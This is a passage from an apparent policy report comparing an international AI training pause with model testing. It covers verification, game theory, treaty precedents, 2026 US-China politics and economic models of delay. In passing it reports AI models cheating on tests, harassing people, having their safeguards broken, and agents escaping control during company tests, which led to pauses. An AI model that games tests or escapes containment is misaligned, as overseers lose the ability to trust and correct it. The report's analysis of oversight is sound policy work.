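But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. Gan calculates that monitoring is worth its cost to the two countries only if catching up takes at least 6.89 months, and that the catch-up time falls below this threshold 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the pause unworkable from the start. The exact figures come from an illustrative scenario, but cheaper verification would make a longer pause possible.

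World compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 Epoch AI analysis, compared with the fourfold growth in Gan's example. A hardwired pause would slow the growth of effective compute further by stopping the supply of training-capable chips, but better methods would still make the remaining chips more productive. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency has roughly the effect of doubling compute every seven and a half months, which is not far from Gan's assumption. A freeze on chips without a slowdown in research might therefore extend the safe period only modestly.

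Confirming a violation and agreeing on a response also use up breakout time. If inspectors need two months and governments need three, a breakout time of six months leaves one month to act. Countries negotiating a pause therefore have reason to agree beforehand on what counts as proof and how they will respond.

### Progress without large training runs

Even a perfect count of chips and training runs could miss some progress. Fine-tuning improves a finished model with a smaller run, and the better tools and longer working time that raised models' scores in AISI's tests need no further training. Running models also takes less compute over time. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

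*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats the powers to restrict training, inference and later improvements as separate. A treaty would have to control inference once a dangerous model existed, and the methods for doing this in chips or their software are among the least ready.

The hardwired pause would address part of this problem. Holliday argues that AI systems running on inference-only chips couldn't improve themselves by training successors. They could still help researchers find better training methods, which would make any hidden training-capable chips more valuable. Chips that ran only approved models might reduce this risk if governments approved only models that refuse to do AI research. MIRI's researchers thought developers could already instruct models to refuse. But AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so inspectors would need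 evidence that the instruction held up when users tried to get around it.

Government evaluation bodies could help develop ways to verify a pause. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that such institutes could fund the research and help run pilot projects. AISI and its counterparts could begin testing power meters, network taps and the rerunning of declared jobs in real data centres without waiting for a treaty, if the companies that own the data centres gave them access.

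## Would states agree to a pause and keep to it?

Inspections are useful only if governments sign an agreement that allows them. Whether the US and China would sign depends on what each expects to gain by racing, how much it fears a catastrophe, and whether it believes the other would stop.

### The choice as a game

Suppose two states each choose to race or to pause. If both pause, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets a lead. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would lower each state's score by 100, whoever caused it. The risk is *r* if one state races and 1.5*r* if both do, because each would hurry to beat the other. These numbers are invented.

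| What happens | Score if *r* is 5% | Score if *r* is 15% | Score if *r* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | +5 | −5 | −20 |
| This state pauses alone | −15 | −25 | −40 |
| Both race | −7.5 | −22.5 | −45 |

At 5%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score −7.5, although both would prefer a joint pause.

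At 15%, a state still does better by racing if the other races, but it now does better by pausing if the other pauses. This is an assurance game, in which each side will stop if it trusts the other to stop. At 30%, a state does better by pausing even if the other races.

The first change comes at a risk of 10%, where the expected loss from racing alone (100*r*) equals the value of the lead. In general, a state prefers to join a pause once the risk multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the value of the lead. A government that values the lead at 30 will want to race until the risk passes 30%. One that puts the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, perhaps because it could mean extinction, will want a joint pause at any risk above 1%. Two governments can therefore accept the same risk estimate and still choose differently.

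The second change comes at 20%. Above that, a state that stops alone cuts the risk by enough to make up for falling behind.

When the risk *r* is between 10% and 20%, a state should pause only if it thinks the chance that the other will pause is greater than 0.2/*r* − 1. This threshold is 67% when the risk is 12% and 33% when it is 15%. But both governments have to believe in the danger. If Beijing puts the risk at 15% and Washington puts it at 5%, Washington will race, and Beijing will race too because it expects Washington to.

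Verification can make a pause hold even at 5%. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *d*, and the other state then starts racing in time to cancel the lead. Cheating scores 5 if undetected and −7.5 if caught, an average of 5 − 12.5*d*. It stops being worthwhile once *d* is above 40%, so inspectors could miss more than half of violations and still deter them. If the response were slow enough for the cheating state to keep half its lead, inspectors would need to catch 67%. If the response were prompt and sanctions lowered the cheating state's score by a further 12.5, 20% would be enough.

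At 15%, neither state wants to cheat if the other has paused, and the inspectors' main job is to reassure each state that the other has paused.

The game gives a joint pause a score of 0, but a pause would also delay the benefits of AI. If each state valued those benefits at 5, the first change would come at 15% instead of 10%. The game also leaves out the companies that profit from racing, which real governments have to manage, and the other countries that could enter the race once the two leaders stopped.

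### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September they set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts, which say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and commit no one to any limits. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way.

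The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November differently.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Humans must take part in any major military decision | Not in its published account |
| Safety | The two presidents will set up "joint guardrails" | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
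| What comes next | No timetable for the guardrails | An action plan for the relationship as a whole |
| Limits on training | None | None |

The military understanding comes from Bessent's television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It concerns how armies use AI, and Bessent stressed that it would not affect the competition to build AI. He said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

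Trump has spoken both for and against limits on AI. In Shenzhen he said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In Washington on 20 November he announced the guardrails, saying the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". In game-theoretic terms, a president who believes this puts a very high value on the lead, so he would need to see a very high risk before he preferred a joint pause. Xi has spoken more consistently about human control, but calling for restraint is easier when your country is behind.

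### Chips as a bargaining tool

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Nvidia's H200 remains the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, though Bessent said they were ordering few. Jensen Huang, who favoured selling chips to China, had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

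Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, thinks tighter controls would strengthen America's position if it sought a treaty. China would have more reason to accept a joint pause if it expected to lose the race. But a treaty that froze each side where it stood would make China's disadvantage permanent. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, said the US seemed to want to keep its advantage while both countries managed the risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

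The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as Trump acknowledged. If China succeeded, inspectors could no longer track nearly all advanced chips from a few factories outside China, which is one of the more promising ways to verify a pause. Bessent thinks China is many years from that point.

### The United Nations and the G20

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. These requests are closer to evaluation bodies than to a pause. The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's Romanian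 report *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

Government interest is growing. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. But UN Secretary-General Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to take up the proposal.

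Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will divide their attention between AI and trade, since their tariff truce expires on 10 January. The meeting could produce details of the guardrails, but neither government has promised any.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, when Burnham hopes to agree his Manchester Compact, which would not halt training. The G20 has an advantage over the existing network of testing institutes because China is a member. But G20 declarations need consensus and don't legally bind anyone, so even a successful compact would have to become a treaty before it could support a binding pause.

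### Congress and the voters

In the US, the bill closest to a pause is Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would stop training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more until its new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing a system to the public. According to The Standard, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year industry ban.

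The House bill (H.R. 10538) is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version (S. 5493) is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. In the game, their objection is right if the risk is below 20% but not if it is higher.

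Democrats won the November midterm elections and will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Wiblin's count. If every Democrat voted for a pause, they would need this much Republican help:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster (a delaying tactic) in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a presidential veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
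| Override a presidential veto in the House | 290 | up to 40 |

Wiblin thinks some kind of AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the rules. He guesses that changing Trump's mind or winning over enough of Congress would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hack.

A treaty would be even harder to achieve than a domestic pause. Congress can pass a domestic pause over the president's objection, but only the president can negotiate with China, and the Senate must then approve a treaty by two thirds of those voting. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although the US had helped negotiate it. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the US is unlikely to join a binding pause before then unless he changes his mind.

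Voters are more willing than the president to slow down. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. The last result matches a 2025 Gallup survey that asked people whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI quickly with fewer rules.

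People can prefer rules to speed without wanting a halt. A more relevant 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, found that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. None of these questions covers whether the US should stop if China carried on, the argument voters would hear most often in a real debate. Wiblin also ranks AI as only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans in November, so few members of Congress are likely to lose their seats for opposing a pause.

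### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The US, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, though they had signed nothing that obliged them to. The halt lasted almost three years because each side could detect the other's large explosions and because people around the world were alarmed about radioactive fallout.

The arrangement weakened before it collapsed. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the US free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never taken part, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The US resumed underground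 tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April.

The Soviet Union had prepared its tests while the halt was still in force, and nothing forbade this. A state could do the same during an informal AI pause by stockpiling chips and data and improving its training methods. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by making a state give up its larger groups of chips before it leaves. An AI pause would also be harder than a halt to bomb tests because training runs are harder to detect than explosions, and because companies could lose customers by pausing, which was not a concern in 1958.

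### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

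Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet biological weapons program, later said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. But the US had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The assurance game failed because the Soviets had no means of checking, so they raced against a rival that had already stopped.

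A pause on training would be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, because large training runs are easier to find than germs, which a state can grow in buildings that look like vaccine plants. Restrictions on AI research would be harder to verify, as the convention is, since a new training method, like a dangerous microbe, needs little space and has legitimate uses. States may also be more tempted to cheat on a pause, because a more capable model is useful every day, while a biological weapon is useful only in a war.

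### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deserves much of the credit. Under it, most countries promised never to acquire the weapons. In return they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the existing nuclear states would negotiate disarmament. International inspectors check nuclear material. Many countries also felt less need for a bomb because the US had promised to defend them.

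The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel doesn't admit it. Iraq ran a secret programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War, which led governments to strengthen the inspections. North Korea broke the treaty's rules while it was a member, then withdrew and built nuclear weapons.

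The most important difference from an AI pause is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest countries keep their weapons. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to it because they wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and their own stockpiles grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in 1986. A pause on frontier training would require the two leaders in AI, the US and China, to restrain themselves first. The treaty is better evidence that, if they did agree, they could bring most other countries along by offering access to existing AI systems and threatening to cut off chips.

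### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every UN member has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Governments tightened the limits as the science improved, paid poorer countries to switch, and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

The protocol worked partly because it required cuts that were already worth making. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the country would gain more than $1.3 trillion, at a cost of about $21 billion, by cutting these chemicals even if no other country did. The US was therefore in the game's 30% column, where a state should stop whatever others do. DuPont, the largest producer, supported limits once it expected to sell substitutes.

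Cheating on the ozone treaty could also be detected from outside. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Air samples can reveal a banned chemical without anyone's permission, but a training run can't be detected that way. The closest substitutes for more advanced AI are existing models and specialised systems, and their owners can't be sure that customers would accept them instead of something better. Governments also don't agree that the danger from AI is as clear as the damage to the ozone layer was.

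### What four cases can show

Two of these agreements largely held and two failed. Even if they were a random sample of similar agreements, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7% to 93% because there are only four cases.

These cases aren't a random sample. People know about them because states reached some kind of agreement. A fair count would include proposals that failed before that point, such as the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. Leaving these out makes states look more willing to agree than they are.

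The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because they sign the ones that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. The Montreal Protocol fits that description fairly well for the US. A pause on frontier AI would require much more, so states would probably comply with it less well than they do with ordinary treaties.

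Other biases can make treaties look more or less successful than they were. Secret cheating looks like compliance until somebody exposes it, as it did for years under the Biological Weapons Convention, so some apparent successes may be failures. But people remember a dramatic breach longer than decades of quiet compliance. People arguing about AI can also choose examples that suit them, and supporters of a pause tend to cite the Montreal Protocol while sceptics cite the Soviet biological weapons programme.

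## What a pause would gain and what it would cost

If the US and China signed a pause and kept to it, the gain would depend on how researchers and governments used the time, because delay alone doesn't make a future AI system safer. For the pause to be worthwhile, that gain would have to outweigh what everybody gave up by waiting.

### A formula for the time gained

A simple formula shows how much depends on the pace of safety work:

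R(T) = R₀ × e^(−rT)

R₀ is the chance of a catastrophe without a pause, *T* is the length of the pause in years, and *r* is the yearly rate at which safety work cuts the risk. If R₀ is 10% and *r* is 0.1, each year of work removes about 9.5% of the remaining risk, and a ten-year pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe to about 3.7%.

| Yearly rate *r* | Risk after 2 years | Risk after 10 years | Years needed to halve the risk |
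|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | Never |
| 0.01 | 9.8% | 9.0% | 69 |
| 0.05 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 8.2% | 3.7% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 5.5% | 0.5% | 2.3 |

If *r* is 0.01, ten years of inspections and restrictions lower the risk by less than one percentage point, about as much as six months would if *r* were 0.2. If *r* is zero, a pause only postpones the danger, though the delay still has some value because people would live through the extra years.

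The formula treats *r* as constant, but it probably isn't. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built AGI (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work) but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help them. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at an ordinary pace, and then very slow progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 1 in the first year and 0.1 afterwards. The first year would cut a 10% risk to 3.7%, and the next nine would cut it only to 1.5%.

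The AI Futures Project also values late months more than early ones, because more capable AI systems could do some of the safety research. The group hopes regulation could cut takeover risk from 75% to 40%. If that fall came entirely from the year or so that the US could gain by acting alone, *r* would be about 0.6. Some of the fall would come from safer methods instead, so the estimate implies a lower *r*.

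These guesses favour saving a pause until AI is more capable, although a pause is harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists.

### The 2023 debate over whether a pause would backfire

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a debate on whether to campaign for a pause. According to the organiser's announcement, *Debate series: should we push for a pause on the development of AI?*, David Manheim would explain what a pause would involve, Nora Belrose would cover the risks, and Thomas Larsen would describe a concrete policy.

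Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that freezing models would also freeze safety research, because researchers need to try something on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. As evidence, she cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They wrote theory and argued about philosophy instead, and in her view very little of it turned out to be useful. She also doubted that anyone could separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both better behaved and more useful.

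Belrose was also optimistic about the danger itself, because researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with every connection in a child's brain. Training alters those numbers directly, so she thought it would almost certainly weaken a model's secret plan to cause harm. If she is right, R₀ is low and a pause has little risk to remove, even if *r* is high.

Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, broadly agreed with Manheim. Both wanted a multilateral agreement to pause large training runs, and both thought the response couldn't wait. Belrose had mostly criticised a pause that some countries would not join and during which chips would keep improving, because she thought a global pause was very unlikely. She later clarified that she would oppose even a successful global pause, because the powers needed to enforce it could lead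 to permanent tyranny.

Belrose also argued that supporters of a pause bear the burden of proof, because governments let most new technologies develop freely. A reader of the essay replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who takes the danger from AI seriously should reverse the burden. The reader thought the main question was whether other countries would join a pause.

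Events since 2023 support parts of both cases. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, meaning more inclined to do what its users want. By 2026 AISI had caught newer models cheating on tests and harassing real people, so her optimism looks premature. But researchers could hardly have studied those problems using GPT-4, which supports her claim that they learn something from newer models.

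Her historical evidence is weaker against a pause that starts now, because it compares researchers who had no general-purpose model with researchers who had one. A pause in December 2026 would leave researchers with models that can run long projects on their own and a backlog of known faults in those models. They could probably make progress for some years before they ran out of useful experiments. It is harder to know whether their solutions would also work on much more capable systems, and they could fully settle that only by testing a more capable system.

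### What people did with earlier pauses

Actual pauses give some evidence about *r*, although none of them resembles a decade-long halt to frontier training.

**Recombinant DNA, 1974–75.** In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The request had no legal force, but laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these principles in 1976.

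The seven-month pause before Asilomar led to a workable set of rules. To make the experiments safer, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss also developed a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In this case *r* was probably high, because researchers knew which accident they feared and could reduce its likelihood without first doing the forbidden experiments. The pause did little to slow research, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. But the government soon relaxed its guidelines because the feared harms hadn't appeared, so R₀ may have been low all along.

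**Gain-of-function research, 2014–17.** In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It suspended about 20 projects and later let roughly half continue. Officials commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages and took advice from a biosecurity panel. In December 2017 they lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

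The three-year pause therefore produced a review procedure, but not a safer way to do the experiments. It covered only American government funding, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on. It also did not settle the argument, since President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025. A long pause may do little good if the people involved spend most of it deciding who should approve what.

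In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their agents escaped control during tests. OpenAI described its summer pause in *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press covered the wider one in September. Anthropic explained its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Company and time | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by trial and reward to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September |
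| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of that kind of training | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had added safeguards | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, then GPT-6.2 Astra released by 1 December |
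| Anthropic, November | Training of its newest model | Six weeks | Still in progress |

These pauses show that a company can stop important work quickly when it sees a specific problem. OpenAI tightened its internal controls, which engineers know how to do, so even a short break could have been useful. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and neither published estimates of the risk before and after its pause, so outsiders can't calculate *r* from them. The releases that followed suggest that the pauses gave the companies time to fix containment and security, but not to learn how to control far more capable AI.

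### What waiting would cost

**Delayed benefits.** About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and Bostrom thinks advanced AI could eventually prevent many of those deaths. A pause would also prolong other risks that better AI might reduce, and he worries that it could cause a recession. If people could keep using existing models, as they could under the hardwired pause, the world would lose only what newer models would have added. Nobody knows how much that is, but it would probably grow the longer the pause lasted.

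**Compute overhang.** If chips keep improving while training stops, developers will have far more computing power when a pause ends and may make a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Belrose calculated that if the computing power a given sum buys kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. She thought most of the danger from AI came from sudden leaps, because they would give researchers little time to notice and correct problems.

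If an overhang made the transition 50% more dangerous, then with *r* at 0.1 the first four years of safety work would only cancel the extra risk, and a ten-year pause would leave a risk of 5.5% instead of 3.7%. With *r* at 0.02, cancelling the extra risk would take 20 years. The 50% figure is invented, but the example shows that a badly designed pause can increase the risk if safety work is slow.

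The research group AI Impacts concluded that other technologies had not shown this kind of overhang. A reader replied that AI may be different, because progress in most technologies is limited by research in their own field, while progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power. A pause could reduce the problem by limiting chip production, or by raising the training limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once. Stopping better training methods from accumulating would be harder.

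**Less careful developers.** Belrose expected that under a partial pause, the least cautious researchers would move to countries that stayed out, secret laboratories would rent chips there, and those countries' governments would invest heavily to overtake the others. This objection is convincing against a pause by a few Western countries but much weaker against one that includes China. Bostrom warns that even then, a national security exemption could move AI work into military programmes, where outsiders would know less about it.

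A pause would need an authority to inspect data centres, punish violators and decide when the danger has passed, and Bostrom and Belrose both fear that this authority could become oppressive. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause would never end, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have reasons to wait a few more years. MIRI's draft has no end date, and either the US or China could block a vote to relax its limits.

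Weak enforcement avoids some of this danger but makes cheating more likely. Bostrom is more comfortable with a limited arrangement in which the US and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle. This would limit the enforcers' power but leave safety researchers less time.

### Three economic models of the trade-off

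Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh these gains and costs mathematically. The best-known attempts are Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), and Bostrom's paper. Their conclusions differ mainly because their starting assumptions differ.

| Model | What society chooses | Assumption that drives the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
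| Jones | How much extinction risk to accept for faster growth | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Anything from stopping at once to accepting a one-in-three risk |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | How fast to adopt AI across the economy | People learn about the danger as time passes, even without using AI | Adoption over about 40 to 60 years |
| Bostrom | When to launch superintelligence | Only people alive now count, and success could let them live for centuries | Usually a short delay or none |

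In the simplest version of the model in Jones's 2023 working paper, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Under those assumptions, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (10% growth divided by 1% risk). A year of life is now worth about six years of consumption to the average American, and that figure rises as people get richer.

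How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value and on the yearly risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 1% and extra consumption loses its value slowly (log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. If consumption loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start.

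Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction more than greater wealth does. Under the more cautious assumption about consumption, Jones finds that a single gamble on AI that brings 10% growth is worth taking only if the risk of extinction is below 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because the added years of life offset the risk of extinction.

Jones's model leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting, so it can't be used to work out how long a pause should last. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added decisions about pausing. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made his code miss the best overall solutions, and that a pause was the better choice in some cases once he corrected it.

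In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it won't be able to go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their example, people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. Their estimate falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and about 3% after forty. It is therefore best to adopt AI slowly at first. When the possible damage is large, faster AI progress calls for slower adoption, because a more capable technology also does more harm. Private firms adopt AI too fast because they don't pay for all the damage.

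This is a good argument for caution in deploying existing AI, but a weaker one for pausing training. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger becomes apparent at the same speed however many industries use AI. If nobody has trained a potentially dangerous system, ten years without incident are little evidence of whether one would be safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help society learn, which is close to Belrose's argument for continuing.

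Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising that average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below about 97%.

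When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is

T* = (1/r) × ln[R₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after success (1/1,400) and ln is the natural logarithm. If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula balances the lives saved by safer AI against the people who would die while waiting for it.

| Starting risk R₀ | Yearly rate *r* | Best delay if success brings 1,400 years | Best delay if success brings 60 years |
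|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | None | 4.1 years |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 50% | 0.1 | 9.5 years | 20 years |

Under Bostrom's formula, the best pause is zero for the example at the start of this section, where R₀ is 10% and *r* is 0.1. It rises to four years if superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, a case he considers elsewhere in the paper. The assumption about medicine therefore matters as much as the assumption about safety research. In other versions of his model, the best pause is longer if people value distant years less and shorter if life after success is much better.

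Bostrom's critics object to more than his numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, he is among those who supposedly gain from an early launch, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on his figures and says he set aside the aim of minimising existential risk, an aim that would also take future generations into account.

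Counting future generations can lengthen the pause greatly. If the goal is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and other catastrophes such as nuclear war carry a risk of *b* a year, a further year of waiting is worthwhile as long as r × R(T) / (1 − R(T)) is greater than *b*. With an initial AI risk R₀ of 10%, falling at a rate *r* of 0.1 a year, the best pause lasts about 23 years if *b* is 0.1%, but less than one year if *b* is 1%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier model of this kind, also found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from AI. Two people who agree about the danger of AI and the speed of safety research can therefore want pauses of zero and 23 years, because they disagree about whose lives count or how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI.

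## Putting the two strategies in one calculation

A small model can compare testing and a pause by the share of AI risk each removes. All its inputs are invented, so it is useful only for showing which inputs change the answer. The letters have different meanings here than earlier in the report.

Testing cuts the risk by *d* × *a* × *m*:

- *d* is the share of the risk that tests detect in time.
- *a* is the chance that somebody acts on a finding.
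- *m* is the share of the detected risk that the action removes.

A pause cuts the risk by *q* × [*h* × *s* − (1 − *h*) × *b*]:

- *q* is the chance that states agree to a pause in time.
- *h* is the chance that the pause holds.
- *s* is the share of the risk that a pause removes if it holds.
- *b* is the risk that a failed pause adds, as a share of the original risk. A pause might add risk if the careful developers stopped while a reckless one carried on in secret.

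Suppose tests detect half of the risk, somebody acts on 40% of the findings, and each action removes half of the risk it addresses. Testing then cuts the risk by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Suppose also that an agreed pause has a 60% chance of holding, removes 60% of the risk if it holds, and adds 20% if it fails. The pause then cuts the risk by 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 28%.

An agreed pause would reduce risk almost three times as much as testing, but states may never agree to one. The pause has the larger expected effect only if *q* is above 0.10 ÷ 0.28, or about 36%. Neither the United States nor China has accepted any limit on training, so 36% looks high for the next few years. Anyone who accepts these inputs should expect testing to reduce risk more.

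### Which inputs reverse the answer

This table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed input | Testing cuts risk by | An agreed pause cuts risk by | The pause wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 28% | 36% |
| Tests detect 20% of the risk | 4% | 28% | 14% |
| Tests detect 90% of the risk | 18% | 28% | 64% |
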